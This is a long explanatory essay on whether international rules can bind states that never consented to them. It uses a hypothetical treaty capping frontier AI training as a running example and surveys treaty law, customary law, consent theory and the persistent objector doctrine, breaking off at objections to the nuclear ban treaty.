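# Whether International Rules Can Bind States That Never Consented to Them

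## How states come to be bound by international law

International law is the body of rules that states accept as governing their dealings with one another, from the treatment of diplomats to the width of territorial seas. No world parliament enacts it, and most of it has developed piecemeal from agreements, so the usual explanation for why a state must obey a rule is that the state agreed to it. The best-known statement of this idea is in the Lotus judgment of 1927. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, calls consent the primary means by which states make these rules and take on duties under them, but lists exceptions, including customary law and the decisions of the UN Security Council. These exceptions raise the question of whether international rules can, and should, bind a state that never consented to them.

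Suppose that 150 states conclude a treaty capping the training of the most capable AI systems. No party may train a system using more than a fixed amount of computing power, or let a company on its territory do so. One state with the chips, engineers and money to exceed the cap refuses to join. It is a holdout state, meaning one that is able to do what a rule forbids and refuses to accept the rule. "Non-party" is a broader term for any state that has not joined the treaty, including the forty or so other UN members that may have no AI industry and no objection to the cap.

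No such treaty exists. The nearest thing to it in late 2026 is a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the United States nor China is part of the initiative, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026). Their stated positions differ. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. It is therefore realistic to plan for a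 capable state refusing to join.

### Treaties

Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the founding text of the UN's main court, is the standard list of the sources of international law. The judges apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. They use earlier judgments and the writings of scholars only as a subsidiary means of working out what the rules are.

A state joins a treaty in stages, and the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the rules for each. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless they choose a different rule by the same majority. So the 150 states could adopt their AI treaty over the holdout's vote. But adoption only settles the wording. A state takes on the treaty's duties when it expresses its consent to them, usually by ratification, the formal act that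 follows signature. A state that has signed subject to ratification has a more limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. Some governments stop before ratifying. Pavel gives the example of the United States, which took part in negotiating the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and then declined to ratify it.

Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cover states that are not party to a treaty, which the Convention calls "third States". Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third State without its consent. A duty arises under Article 35 only if the parties meant the treaty to create one and the third State accepts it expressly and in writing. Under Article 36, a third State is presumed to assent to a right until it indicates otherwise.

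If the AI treaty opened its shared safety research to all states, the holdout could use that research without signing anything, but it would have to meet the treaty's conditions for using it. A clever drafter could make those conditions extensive. Under Article 37, if a non-party has accepted a duty, the parties need its agreement to change or cancel that duty, unless they and the non-party agreed otherwise. The article also lets the parties take back a right more easily, unless they meant it to be irrevocable.

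*Treaties and Third States (1975)*, a study from the years just after the Convention, treats these articles as clearly favoring a strict view of consent over more flexible ones. A treaty alone imposes no duty on a state that stays out of it, whether 150 or 192 other states ratify.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. However, Article 38 of the Convention recognizes that a rule in a treaty may still bind a non-party as customary international law.

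### Custom, and how a treaty rule can turn into it

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law formed by a general practice of states together with *opinio juris*, the belief that law requires or permits the practice. The usual modern guide is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. The *Draft conclusions* require the practice to be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". It need not be old, but some time has to pass.

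*Opinio juris* separates law from habit. The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) gives the example of the red carpet, which states roll out for visiting heads of state without thinking the law requires it. A conviction that something ought to be law is also not enough if states do not act on it in practice.

Neither element has to be unanimous. If acceptance is broad and representative, with little or no objection, the resulting rule binds all states. The United Nations commentaries allow two exceptions: rules that apply only among a limited group of states, and persistent objectors, which are states that openly opposed a rule while it was forming and have kept objecting. It is harder to see this kind of law as agreement, because a state can be bound by a rule it had no part in making.

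A treaty rule can match custom in three ways. The treaty may have written down an existing custom, settled one that was still forming, or started a new practice that states later accepted as law. No existing custom caps AI training, and little practice is emerging that a treaty could settle, so the 150 states would probably have to show that their treaty had started a new practice that states later accepted as law.

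A treaty rule can bind states that never ratified the treaty if it becomes customary law, but this is hard to show. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands tried to hold West Germany to a boundary rule from a convention it had not ratified. The International Court of Justice ruled against them and set out the conditions for a treaty rule to become customary law. The rule must be of a kind that could form the basis of a general rule of law. State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and it must include the practice of the states whose interests the rule affects most. States must also follow the rule in a way that shows they consider it law.

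When the 150 parties in the example keep to the cap, they are doing what their treaty already requires, so their compliance is no evidence that they think the cap binds non-parties. The United Nations commentaries therefore give particular value to what non-parties do and to how parties behave towards them. Wide membership suggests that the rule is generally accepted, but it also leaves few non-parties whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty. In the example, the only non-party able to break the cap is breaking it.

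A UN General Assembly resolution may be evidence of what states accept as law, but it cannot create customary law by itself, and votes against it are evidence against such acceptance. The call by 21 governments in September is weaker evidence because it expresses what they want the rules to be.

### General principles

General principles of law mostly fill gaps that treaties and custom leave. The Court's Statute refers, in older wording, to principles recognised by "civilized nations", while the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) requires recognition by the "community of nations". The Commission adopted that text on second reading in April 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

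Some general principles of law come from national law. To establish one, a lawyer compares legal systems from different regions of the world, finds a principle common to them, and checks that it is compatible with the international system. Other principles may form within the international system, if the community of nations has recognised them as intrinsic to that system. Critics find this second kind hard to distinguish from custom.

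General principles can also bind a state that never agreed to them, because a community can recognize a principle without the consent of each member. They are a poor basis for the AI cap, though, because national legal systems do not share a cap on training runs, and it would be odd to call such a cap intrinsic to international law.

### Ways of not consenting

A state can fail to consent in quite different ways, and the differences matter more for custom than for treaties.

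If 150 states negotiated a treaty among themselves and presented the finished text to the rest, a state that had not been invited would be a non-party like any other. A customary rule could still form without that state, since custom does not require every state's participation.

A state's silence never creates a treaty duty, because Article 35 requires written acceptance. Silence can count as evidence that a state accepts a custom, but only under conditions set out in the United Nations commentaries. The state must have known of the practice, or the practice must have been so public that the state surely knew. It must also have had the time and ability to respond, and the matter must have called for a response, usually because the practice hurt the state's interests. If a small state with no AI industry said nothing about a cap on AI training, it would be hard to count that state as having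 accepted the cap. Silence from a state with several large AI companies would be much better evidence of acceptance.

The holdout state in the example objected. It didn't need to object to avoid being bound by a treaty, since staying out is enough, but its objection may exempt it from an emerging customary rule. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 15, a state is exempt from a customary rule if it objected while the rule was forming, expressed its objection clearly, made it known to other states, and has maintained it since.

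Unlike a state that never joined, a state that withdrew did once consent to the treaty, on terms that may have included a right to leave. Under Articles 42 and 43 of the Vienna Convention, it can leave only in the ways the treaty or the Convention allows, and leaving does not free it from duties it would owe anyway under other law. If the cap had become customary law by then, the state would still have to respect it.

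Last, the state may not have existed when the rule formed. Such a state had no chance to object, and on a literal reading of Conclusion 15 it can never become a persistent objector to older custom. The many states that gained independence after 1945 were in this position. This is probably the hardest case for anyone who holds that all international duties rest on consent.

### What "bound" can mean

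People who seem to disagree about whether the holdout is "bound" are sometimes using the word in different senses. It can mean that the state has a legal duty, or that it is answerable to particular states for a breach, so that they may demand that it stop or make amends. A duty can exist even if a given state has no standing to complain of a breach. A state that does have standing may still find no court to hear its complaint, since the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

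"Bound" can also mean exposed to lawful pressure, through either retorsion or countermeasures. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as refusing trade that no treaty requires, and a state may use it whether or not its target has broken any rule. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take only in response to another state's breach, to make that state stop. Finally, "bound" can mean morally obliged, which depends on harm, fairness and the moral case for letting states decide for themselves.

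Here is how the answers come out for the holdout if it trains a system above the cap.

| Sense of "bound" | The cap exists only in the treaty | The cap has become custom and the holdout objected too late |
|---|---|---|
| Under a legal duty | No | Yes |
| Answerable to particular states | No | Yes, to states that the breach injures; to all others only if the duty runs to the whole international community |
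| Exposed to lawful pressure | Yes, to retorsion | Yes, to retorsion and also to countermeasures by injured states |
| Morally obliged | Depends on the argument | Depends on the argument |

In the middle column, the parties can put heavy pressure on the holdout, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, although it has broken no law. If the holdout gave in, that would not show that the cap was legally binding on it. A legal duty would not settle the moral question either. If the 150 states set the cap just above what their own companies had already built, and below what the holdout needed to catch up, the cap might in time become valid customary law, but the holdout would still have a fair complaint.

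### Doctrines that claim to bind without consent

Several doctrines offer a way to apply a rule to a state that never consented to it. Some create a duty, and others increase the number of states that may enforce one.

- Custom binds states that stayed silent or came late, and the main dispute is over how persistent objectors escape it and how much the practice of specially affected states counts.
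- A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule from which no state may depart, even by treaty, and which only another such rule can change.
- An obligation *erga omnes* is a duty owed to the international community as a whole, so that any state may complain of its breach.
- The common concern of humankind is a legal label for problems, such as climate change, that no state may treat as purely its own affair.
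- An objective regime is an arrangement that some states make in a treaty and that is said to be valid against all states.
- Decisions of the UN Security Council can bind every UN member, including those that opposed them, because each member accepted the UN Charter when it joined.
- The fair-play principle is a moral claim and not a legal doctrine: whoever benefits from others' restraint in a cooperative scheme owes the same restraint.

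## Whether legitimate obligation requires a state's consent

A doctrine that binds states without their consent may be legally valid and still treat them unfairly. Philosophers call a rule legitimate if its makers have a right to impose it and its subjects have a moral reason to obey it. According to consent theory, an international rule is legitimate for a state only if that state has agreed to it.

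### The argument from equality

The argument is short:

- States are independent and equal.
- No one has authority over an equal who has not agreed to it.
- So an international rule binds only the states that have agreed to it.

Padmanabhan (2014), in *The Human Rights Justification for Consent*, traces this reasoning to the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who compared states to people living without a government. On this view, each state is free, none is born the ruler of another, and a state can give up part of its freedom only by choice. The argument relies heavily on the comparison with people, which also causes much of its difficulty, because a state consists of people who may disagree with it.

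The classic statement of the theory comes from a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France and Turkey took their dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey could try Demons only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could try him unless a rule forbade it.

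The Permanent Court of International Justice decided the case for Turkey in 1927 by its president's casting vote, after the judges split evenly. It reasoned that the rules of law that bind states "emanate from their own free will", and that restrictions on a state's independence "cannot therefore be presumed". Under this view, anyone who claims that a state is bound has to identify the rule that binds it.

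Later writers, including Guzman in *Against Consent* (2012) and Pavel, usually end the quotation at "free will". In the same sentence, the judges go on to say that states express this will in treaties or through "usages generally accepted as expressing principles of law". A usage can be generally accepted without every state accepting it, so even the classic statement of consent theory leaves room for custom to bind a state that never agreed. The result also supports the theory less than the case's reputation suggests, because France lost even though it was Turkey's equal and had never agreed that Turkish courts could try its sailors.

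### Two modern defences

Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, defends a limited role for consent and allows that this may now be a minority view. Lister draws on John Locke, who held that political authority comes from the agreement of free people. Critics of Locke often object that hardly any citizens have ever agreed to the state they live under. Lister argues that cooperation between states is different enough for actual consent to be both possible and appropriate. This is plausible as a practical matter, since there are fewer than 200 states and they regularly sign agreements. As an exception, Lister holds that enforcing peremptory norms does not require the consent of the state concerned, provided the list of such norms is kept narrow.

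In a doctoral thesis, van Rooyen argues instead that consent may be necessary for the law of cooperation, through which states pursue shared projects, but not for the law of coexistence, which keeps them from harming one another. The Lotus judges drew a similar distinction when they wrote that rules serve either to regulate relations between coexisting communities or to achieve common aims.

The most developed modern defence of state consent, Besson's (2016) *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, gives up much of the old theory by denying that consent makes international rules valid or legitimate. A multilateral treaty is valid law even though some states never joined it, and a state that consents to something wrong gains no moral reason to do it. For Besson, international law's authority comes mainly from its ability to coordinate states that have to act together and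 reasonably disagree about how. Disagreement is reasonable when people argue in good faith and think as carefully as they can.

Within a country, such disagreement is the usual argument for majority voting, because counting each vote once treats citizens as equals. Besson thinks majority voting among states would not give people an equal say, because states differ enormously in population. People around the world also do not yet have equal enough stakes in common decisions for a global democracy. For now, they can hold power to account only through their own democratic states. Requiring each such state's consent protects its people's equal voice and gives small countries a way to resist domination by large ones.

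Consent therefore works as an exception in Besson's account. Suppose forty states agree to cap the catch of a collapsing fish stock on the high seas, and another state with a large fleet refuses. If the cap coordinates fishing well, it has moral authority over the states that fish there. But if the objector is a democracy, its refusal releases it from the moral duty to comply. Even if the cap had become valid custom and legally bound the objector, that legal duty would lack moral force.

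Besson sets limits on this exception. Only democracies can invoke it, because only their refusal represents their people. A democracy cannot use it to escape rules that protect basic political equality, such as the prohibitions on torture and discrimination. The consent must also be free, fair and informed. Where one of these limits applies, the state is bound like any other. In the fishing case, a dictatorship that refused the cap would therefore be morally bound by it, while a democracy that refused for the same reasons would not.

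### Why agreement binds at all

A state's consent to a treaty does not fully explain why the state must keep it, because it leaves open why consent creates a duty. Lawyers appeal to the rule *pacta sunt servanda*, that agreements must be kept. But if that rule also binds only the states that agreed to it, that agreement needs an earlier one to make it binding, and so on without end. The lawyer J. L. Brierly and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart both made this objection. Follesdal argues in *The Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority* that writing the rule into the Vienna Convention does not help. Several states never joined the Convention, and joining it could not create a duty unless consent were already binding.

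The rules about what counts as consent raise the same difficulty. A state's signature is void if another state obtained it through unlawful force. Yet as Follesdal notes, a peace treaty may bind an aggressor that signed only because of threats the UN Charter allows. States cannot have created all of these rules by consenting to them, since the rules determine which acts count as consent.

A consent theorist can concede the point and lose little by accepting one basic rule that needs no consent, that states must keep their agreements, and basing every other duty on agreement. Most of international law would still be binding. Besson's reply to the philosopher Liam Murphy in *Law Beyond the State* is partly about how much states have in fact agreed to, and even Murphy, a critic, accepts that most states have consented to most of international law.

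The basic rule that agreements bind also needs a justification, which may support other rules too. Follesdal suggests that agreements bind because it is wrong to lead others deliberately to rely on you and then let them down. A state can do that without signing anything. If it spends twenty years encouraging its neighbours to rely on a fishing boundary, and they build their ports accordingly, then it does them much the same wrong by ignoring the boundary as it would by breaking a treaty. This gives some customary rules a moral basis without consent. It does little to justify binding a state that openly objected from the start, because that state told everyone not to rely on it.

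Pavel goes further and argues that equality depends on rules that no state may refuse. A state is sovereign only if others respect its borders and stay out of its government. If each state could decline those duties, every state's independence would depend on the goodwill of its neighbours. Consent theory starts from the equality of states, so it must accept that at least the rules protecting that equality bind states that reject them. That is a serious problem for the claim that authority among equals always requires agreement. But the argument does not show that the fishing cap binds states that reject it, since a state can overfish while respecting every border.

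### States born into existing law

The usual explanation for why older custom binds a new state is that, by becoming a state, a people tacitly consents to the law that comes with statehood.

Padmanabhan shows why it is unconvincing to treat a people's choice of statehood as consent to existing customary rules. A colony might dislike one of these rules so much that it decides against independence, but the rule would still apply to its territory because it binds whichever state rules there. The people live under the rule whether or not they become a state, so choosing statehood cannot be how they accepted it. A state that first hears of a custom after it has formed is in a similar position, since it cannot have agreed to a rule it did not know about.

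One reply is that new states usually soon accept most of the old law by relying on it. A new government that invokes its neighbours' duty to respect its borders, or claims immunity for its president abroad, has endorsed those rules by using them. Besson similarly counts practice and participation as ways of consenting. However, this reply applies only to rules that a state uses, and the dispute is about rules that the state disliked from its first day.

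The consent theorist could also argue that new states benefit from the whole system and so should accept its burdens. That may be a good argument, but it rests on fairness and would be just as strong if the state had never consented to anything.

A third option is to accept the objection and conclude that the law should change to let new states reject older customs when they become independent. This is at least consistent. Besson seems committed to something like it for new democracies, except for rules that protect basic equality. But she also maintains that international law already imposes no obligations without consent. If new states cannot object to older customs, they are a counterexample to that claim.

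### When a government does not speak for its people

If a state's consent matters because it expresses the will of its people, it should matter less when it does not express that will. A government can consent to a rule that its people oppose or reject one that they support.

A dictator may sign a treaty that the population would reject. If such signatures were not binding, other countries could not hold authoritarian states to their promises, and Follesdal notes good reasons to hold them to treaties on climate change, piracy and human rights. A government may also refuse a rule that its people want. The clearest case is a rule against torture, which a government that tortures has reason to oppose. Padmanabhan defends consent but acknowledges that states are the main violators of human rights and that a consent requirement lets them decide which of those rights to accept. Democracies can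 also refuse without popular support. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty submitted to the Senate, so senators who represent a minority of Americans can keep the country out of it.

Guzman, a critic of the consent requirement, gives the practical reply that states have to treat other governments as representing their people unless they are willing to examine how each one came to power. Pavel argues on more principled grounds that even where an authoritarian regime has disabled popular rule, the people may recover it, and international law can protect the state's independence for their sake until they do.

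Padmanabhan treats consent as part of the human right to self-determination. The two main UN human rights covenants recognise this as the right of all peoples to choose their own political system and path of development. A people can hardly exercise that right if outsiders decide which obligations its state will have. Overriding a state's refusal therefore requires a human rights reason weighty enough to justify the degree of interference. The only such reason Padmanabhan finds accepted in practice so far is to hold the few remaining states to obligations that the wider community has already accepted. This helps supporters of a well-established rule much more than it helps anyone proposing a new one.

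Besson reserves the exception for democracies, which fits the reason for valuing consent better than treating all governments alike. But someone has to decide which states qualify, and a coalition that wanted to impose a rule would have an obvious interest in finding its opponent undemocratic. People under a dictatorship may also need protection from foreign powers as much as anyone else. They would still have some under Besson's account, since a rule has to be legitimate on other grounds before it binds anybody, but their state could no longer avoid a rule simply by refusing consent.

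### One state's refusal

The practical complaint about requiring consent is that it gives too much power to states that refuse. In the fishing example, the forty states can limit their own catch without the objector's permission. But the objector's fleet can catch the fish they leave, and if that fleet is big enough, the stock will collapse anyway. A state can block a common solution in this way whenever the solution depends on its participation.

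Guzman analyses the problem with two ideas from economics. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement requires only that the winners gain more than the losers lose. If the cap brought the forty states a total benefit of 100 and the objector a loss of 10, the world would gain 90. The cap would be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but the objector would refuse it because it would lose. If every affected state has to consent, only Pareto improvements are adopted, and many changes that would benefit most of the world are blocked.

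The forty could pay the objector to consent. If they pay 20, the objector comes out 10 ahead and they are still 80 ahead. Guzman agrees that such payments can in theory turn any Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement. In practice, bargaining gets harder as more states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the postwar trade agreement in the 1940s. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 153 members when Guzman wrote, and the round of talks they began in 2001 was still going with no agreement in sight. Payment is also hard to defend morally when the objector is causing the damage, as with a factory owner who will stop poisoning a river only if paid.

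The bargain over patents and copyrights in the 1990s shows how little consent can mean. Developing countries had resisted stronger protection for years, then accepted it as part of the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. On one reading, they traded it for better access to rich countries' markets. Guzman also describes another reading, in which the old trading system was about to disappear and they had to accept the new rules or be shut out of world trade. All of them consented, but some may have been left worse off. If the second reading is right, a formal right to refuse did not protect weaker states from stronger ones.

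Consent theorists can still argue that states need a veto because a rule may raise the world's total welfare by ruining one poor country. Adding up gains and losses does not guard against this. States can also consent in advance to being outvoted. Guzman treats the European Union as the leading exception to the consent requirement, but its members agreed by treaty to be outvoted on many subjects. Christiano (2016) defends a middle position, a qualified requirement of voluntary agreement, and sees no obvious reason why such a system could not treat people as equals and serve the common good.

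Besson replies that states have a moral duty to coordinate on shared problems before any question of consent comes up, and that democracies can be designed to look beyond their own interests. This is only partly reassuring, because although a democracy's refusal need not be selfish, the exception still applies when it is.

Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) concerns global public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach every state whether or not it helps to provide them. Krisch found that formal international law had kept most of its consent requirements, but that governments frustrated by them often bypassed it through informal bodies and pressure from powerful states. A strict consent rule may therefore leave weak states with a veto in a forum that strong states have stopped using. Guzman proposes that states give more weight to soft law, the non-binding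 standards and rulings of international organisations and tribunals, and expect each other to follow it. He would not impose binding treaties on states that object.

### Standards that do without unanimous consent

On the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", which Besson adapts to international law, an authority is legitimate if its subjects better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a state already has reason not to destroy a fish stock that others depend on, but it cannot easily work out alone how much it may catch, because the answer depends on what everyone else is catching. If a common cap is closer to the right figure than the state's own estimate would be, the state should follow the cap instead of recalculating each season.

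To justify imposing the cap on an objector, the cap's supporters would have to show that obeying it would help the objector comply better with those reasons. They would have to show this for each state, so the cap might bind a country with poor data but not one with much better scientists. Raz adds an independence condition, because on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. The objector's refusal carries weight in itself only on those matters, which might include a country's choice of official religion but probably not how much it takes from a shared stock.

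Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, makes the Lockean objection that people's interest in having a state does not by itself give anyone the right to govern them. A financial adviser who could manage your savings much better than you do would still need your permission. The objection is strongest when a rule is for the objector's own good, and Pavel lists protection against such paternalism among the reasons for valuing state consent. The objection is weaker for the fishing cap, which protects other people from the objector's fleet.

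Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), judge the institution that makes the rules. They set four main requirements, and each would give the objector something specific to check:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not violate basic human rights. A cap that left coastal villages without food would fail.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must achieve something that states could not get without it, and not do clearly worse than a feasible alternative. If voluntary quotas would save the stock just as well, the case for compulsion is weak.
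- **Integrity.** It must follow its own procedures and pursue its stated aims. The forty states could not quietly exempt their own fleets.
- **Accountability.** Those affected must be able to get information, challenge decisions and press for changes in how the institution answers to them. The objector would need access to the catch data and a real chance to have the cap revised.

Buchanan and Keohane still expect a legitimate institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states, but they do not think this consent is enough to make it legitimate.

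These views differ on whether a democracy that refuses a fair and well-run cap has a moral duty to comply. On Besson's view it has no such duty, while on Raz's it does if the cap is a better guide than its own judgment. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, its refusal would count against the institution but would not be decisive, and the other states would have to hear its objections before trying to hold it to the cap.

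## States that object persistently to a customary rule

Under the persistent objector doctrine, a state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting while the rule is forming and continuing to object. The International Law Commission set out this doctrine in Conclusion 15 of its 2018 conclusions on custom. It is the closest that custom comes to requiring consent, though a customary rule still binds a state that says nothing.

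### The conditions

The United Nations commentaries illustrate the doctrine with the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water that a coastal state controls. In the twentieth century, some states opposed an emerging rule that let a coastal state claim up to twelve miles, because they preferred a limit of three, four or six.

A state that wanted to stay exempt from the twelve-mile limit had to object before the limit became law. Nobody announces when a custom forms, so the state could not know its deadline. According to the commentaries, it is safest for the state to object as early as possible. James Green points out in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* that even a vigilant state may turn out to have objected too late.

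The state must also make its refusal unambiguous. Doubt about whether the world needs a rule, like the United States' view that AI needs no global controls, is weaker than a state's declaration that it will not be bound. A statement in any form is enough, but action alone probably isn't. Green's review of practice found that other states have not accepted physical acts alone as objection. If a state's trawlers kept fishing eight miles off a foreign coast and the state said nothing, that could look like an ordinary breach.

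Other governments have to hear the objection. A memo that circulated among the state's own ministries would not count.

Finally, the state has to keep objecting, before the rule forms and afterwards. It need not protest on every occasion, especially if everyone knows its position, but it must speak when silence would suggest that it had dropped its objection. Green treats consistency as a separate condition, because a state could object often and still accept the rule now and then. A single explicit statement in favour of the rule seems enough to defeat the objection, and Green gives Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines as an example.

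If the doctrine exists to protect consent, it is odd to require repeated objections, since one clear refusal should be enough, as it is for a treaty. Green concedes this but defends the requirement on practical grounds, because repetition shows that the objector is serious and lets other states know what to expect. On this account, the doctrine allows states to dissent but deliberately makes it difficult.

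### What a successful objector gains

The rule still exists despite the objection, but it is, in the Commission's phrase, "not opposable" to the objector, which means that other states cannot invoke it against that state. If the trawlers' home state had met all the conditions, the coastal state could enforce its twelve-mile limit against boats from everywhere else, but not against these trawlers. Nor could it take countermeasures. It could resort only to retorsion, such as closing its ports to the trawlers if no treaty kept them open.

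The exemption ends when the state drops its objection, either explicitly or through its conduct. For example, the states that had opposed the twelve-mile limit on the territorial sea gave up their objections as part of a wider bargain over the law of the sea.

Once a court finds that a customary rule exists, a state claiming exemption bears the burden of proving its record of objection. If many states have objected, there may be no general practice accepted as law, and therefore no customary rule from which to be exempt. Objection cannot exempt a state from peremptory norms, because no state may depart from them.

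### The judicial record

Courts and writers regularly cite two decisions of the International Court of Justice for the doctrine, and neither needed it.

The Asylum case of 1950 began when Colombia sheltered Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader, in its embassy in Lima. Colombia claimed that a Latin American custom allowed it to decide for itself that his alleged offence was political, which would oblige Peru to let him leave the country. The Court found the practice too uncertain and contradictory to amount to a custom. It added that even if the custom had existed, Colombia could not have invoked it against Peru, which had repudiated it by declining to ratify the relevant conventions.

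The added remark is weak support for a general doctrine because, as *Incoherent and Ineffective* (Dumberry, 2010) notes, it concerned a regional custom. According to the United Nations commentaries, a regional custom binds a state only if that state has accepted it, and the state relying on the custom must prove that it binds the other side. Peru could therefore have won simply by not accepting the custom.

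In the Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries case of 1951, the United Kingdom challenged the lines from which Norway measured its coastal waters. It argued in part that a line across the mouth of a bay could be no longer than ten miles. The Court held that no such general rule existed. It added that the rule would not apply to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast. This remark concerns general custom, but the ruling did not depend on it, since the Court had already found that there was no such rule. Some writers also read the case differently. Elias, in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law*, reports that the jurist Ian Brownlie saw Norway as a late objector whose position other states had come to tolerate.

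The United States later relied on the doctrine twice before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears complaints against states in the Americas. Both disputes, which Green describes in detail in *Persistent Objector Teflon?*, concerned the execution of people for crimes committed before they turned eighteen. In Roach and Pinkerton (1987), the Commission accepted that if custom prohibited such executions, the United States' objections would exempt it. The Commission then found a peremptory norm against executing children, but decided that states had not yet settled on eighteen as the age limit.

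The Inter-American Commission went further in Domingues v United States (2002). A Nevada court had sentenced Michael Domingues to death for killing two people when he was sixteen. The Commission now found that custom did set the minimum age for offenders facing execution at eighteen, measured at the time of the crime. It also held that the rule was peremptory, so no objection, "persistent or otherwise", could exempt the United States.

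Green sympathises with the result but thinks the reasoning was wrong. A norm becomes peremptory only if states generally accept it as peremptory, and few scholars think they had done so for this age limit. The Inter-American Commission could have relied on a simpler ground, which it mentioned in passing. The United States had not objected consistently, because its federal minimum age for the death penalty was eighteen and it had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention without a reservation on the point. A decision on that basis would have applied the doctrine's ordinary conditions without invoking peremptory norms.

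The United States kept its policy for about three years after the decision, until its Supreme Court held in Roper v. Simmons (2005) that the Constitution forbade such executions.

None of the decisions in Asylum, Fisheries and Domingues freed a state from an established rule of general custom. The objector won in the first two cases, but the alleged rule did not exist in either. Domingues did involve an existing rule, and the objector lost.

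### Why states accept the doctrine and rarely use it

Nearly everyone accepted the doctrine, but in a 1985 article, *The Approach of the Different Drummer*, the American lawyer Ted Stein found it much easier to name occasions when a state could have relied on it and did not than occasions when a state had. He noted that even the written arguments in the Fisheries case cited a few scholars in support of the doctrine but no examples of state conduct.

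One reason is that the doctrine is a fallback. A government that dislikes a rule will first deny that the rule is law, and it needs an exemption only if that fails. The United States argued this way in 2005, in a suit by Vietnamese nationals against American companies over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War. As Dumberry recounts, the government told the court that even if a rule against chemical herbicides had existed, the United States was exempt because of its public statements. The court dismissed the suit.

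Another explanation is that objectors tend to give in. The American scholar Jonathan Charney found no state that had kept its exemption once a rule was well accepted, and Dumberry points out that several of the doctrine's supporters acknowledge this pattern. If states that object only end up accepting the rule later, the right to object gives them very little protection.

Elias questions how much the standard examples prove. Japan opposed the twelve-mile fishing zones that other Pacific states claimed from the 1960s, but eventually accepted them. Until then, the coastal states had to negotiate with Japan to keep its boats out, and the agreements were deliberately vague about whether the zones were lawful. The United States resisted coastal states' claims over migratory tuna and imposed trade embargoes on states that seized its boats. In 1987 it signed a treaty with twelve Pacific island states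 that allowed American vessels to fish for tuna across a huge area. Both countries ended up bargaining, and their refusal to accept the rule presumably helped them. But both also had large economies and big fishing fleets, so it is hard to tell how much the doctrine added to the leverage their size already gave them.

Dumberry criticizes the doctrine partly for this thin record and partly for its logic. Supporters usually say that it keeps custom consensual by letting each state withhold agreement. But new states cannot do this for customs that formed before they existed, and if consent is the reason for the exemption, it is difficult to see why only older states should have it.

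Green defends the doctrine mainly by pointing to state practice. In 2014 the American scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote that no state had ever invoked it. Green shows that this is false, and finds that states have used the doctrine more often in this century, though still not very often. A substantial minority of the International Law Commission's members doubted that the doctrine existed or that practice supported it well enough to include it in the Commission's conclusions. But none of the governments that made submissions to the Commission objected to including it, and Switzerland endorsed it while saying that it had never used it.

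Green makes the stronger case on whether the doctrine is part of international law. A rule about who is exempt can be valid even if few states ever claim the exemption, as long as states accept the rule, and they do. This does not answer Dumberry's objection about consent, which concerns the doctrine's purpose. Green acknowledges that the doctrine has conceptual problems but leaves them largely unanswered. Most likely, the doctrine exists but does not make customary law a system based on consent.

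Both camps cite apartheid South Africa more than any other example. South Africa objected repeatedly while a rule against apartheid was forming, and it raised the persistent objector argument at the International Court of Justice when Ethiopia and Liberia challenged its administration of South West Africa, now Namibia. The Court dismissed that case in 1966 on other grounds. South Africa gained nothing from its objections, since other states generally regarded apartheid as unlawful anyway. Sceptics can take this as proof that persistent objection does not work, but Dumberry, though a sceptic, gives the example limited weight because the prohibition of apartheid is a peremptory norm. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether a state can escape an ordinary rule, such as one on fishing zones.

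### Objections to the nuclear ban treaty

The clearest current attempt to build a record of objection concerns the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to the UN disarmament office's *Treaty overview*, the treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, among other things. States adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, NDTV reported. The United States, Britain and France, which had boycotted the talks, immediately declared that they did not intend ever to join the treaty and that their legal obligations would not change.

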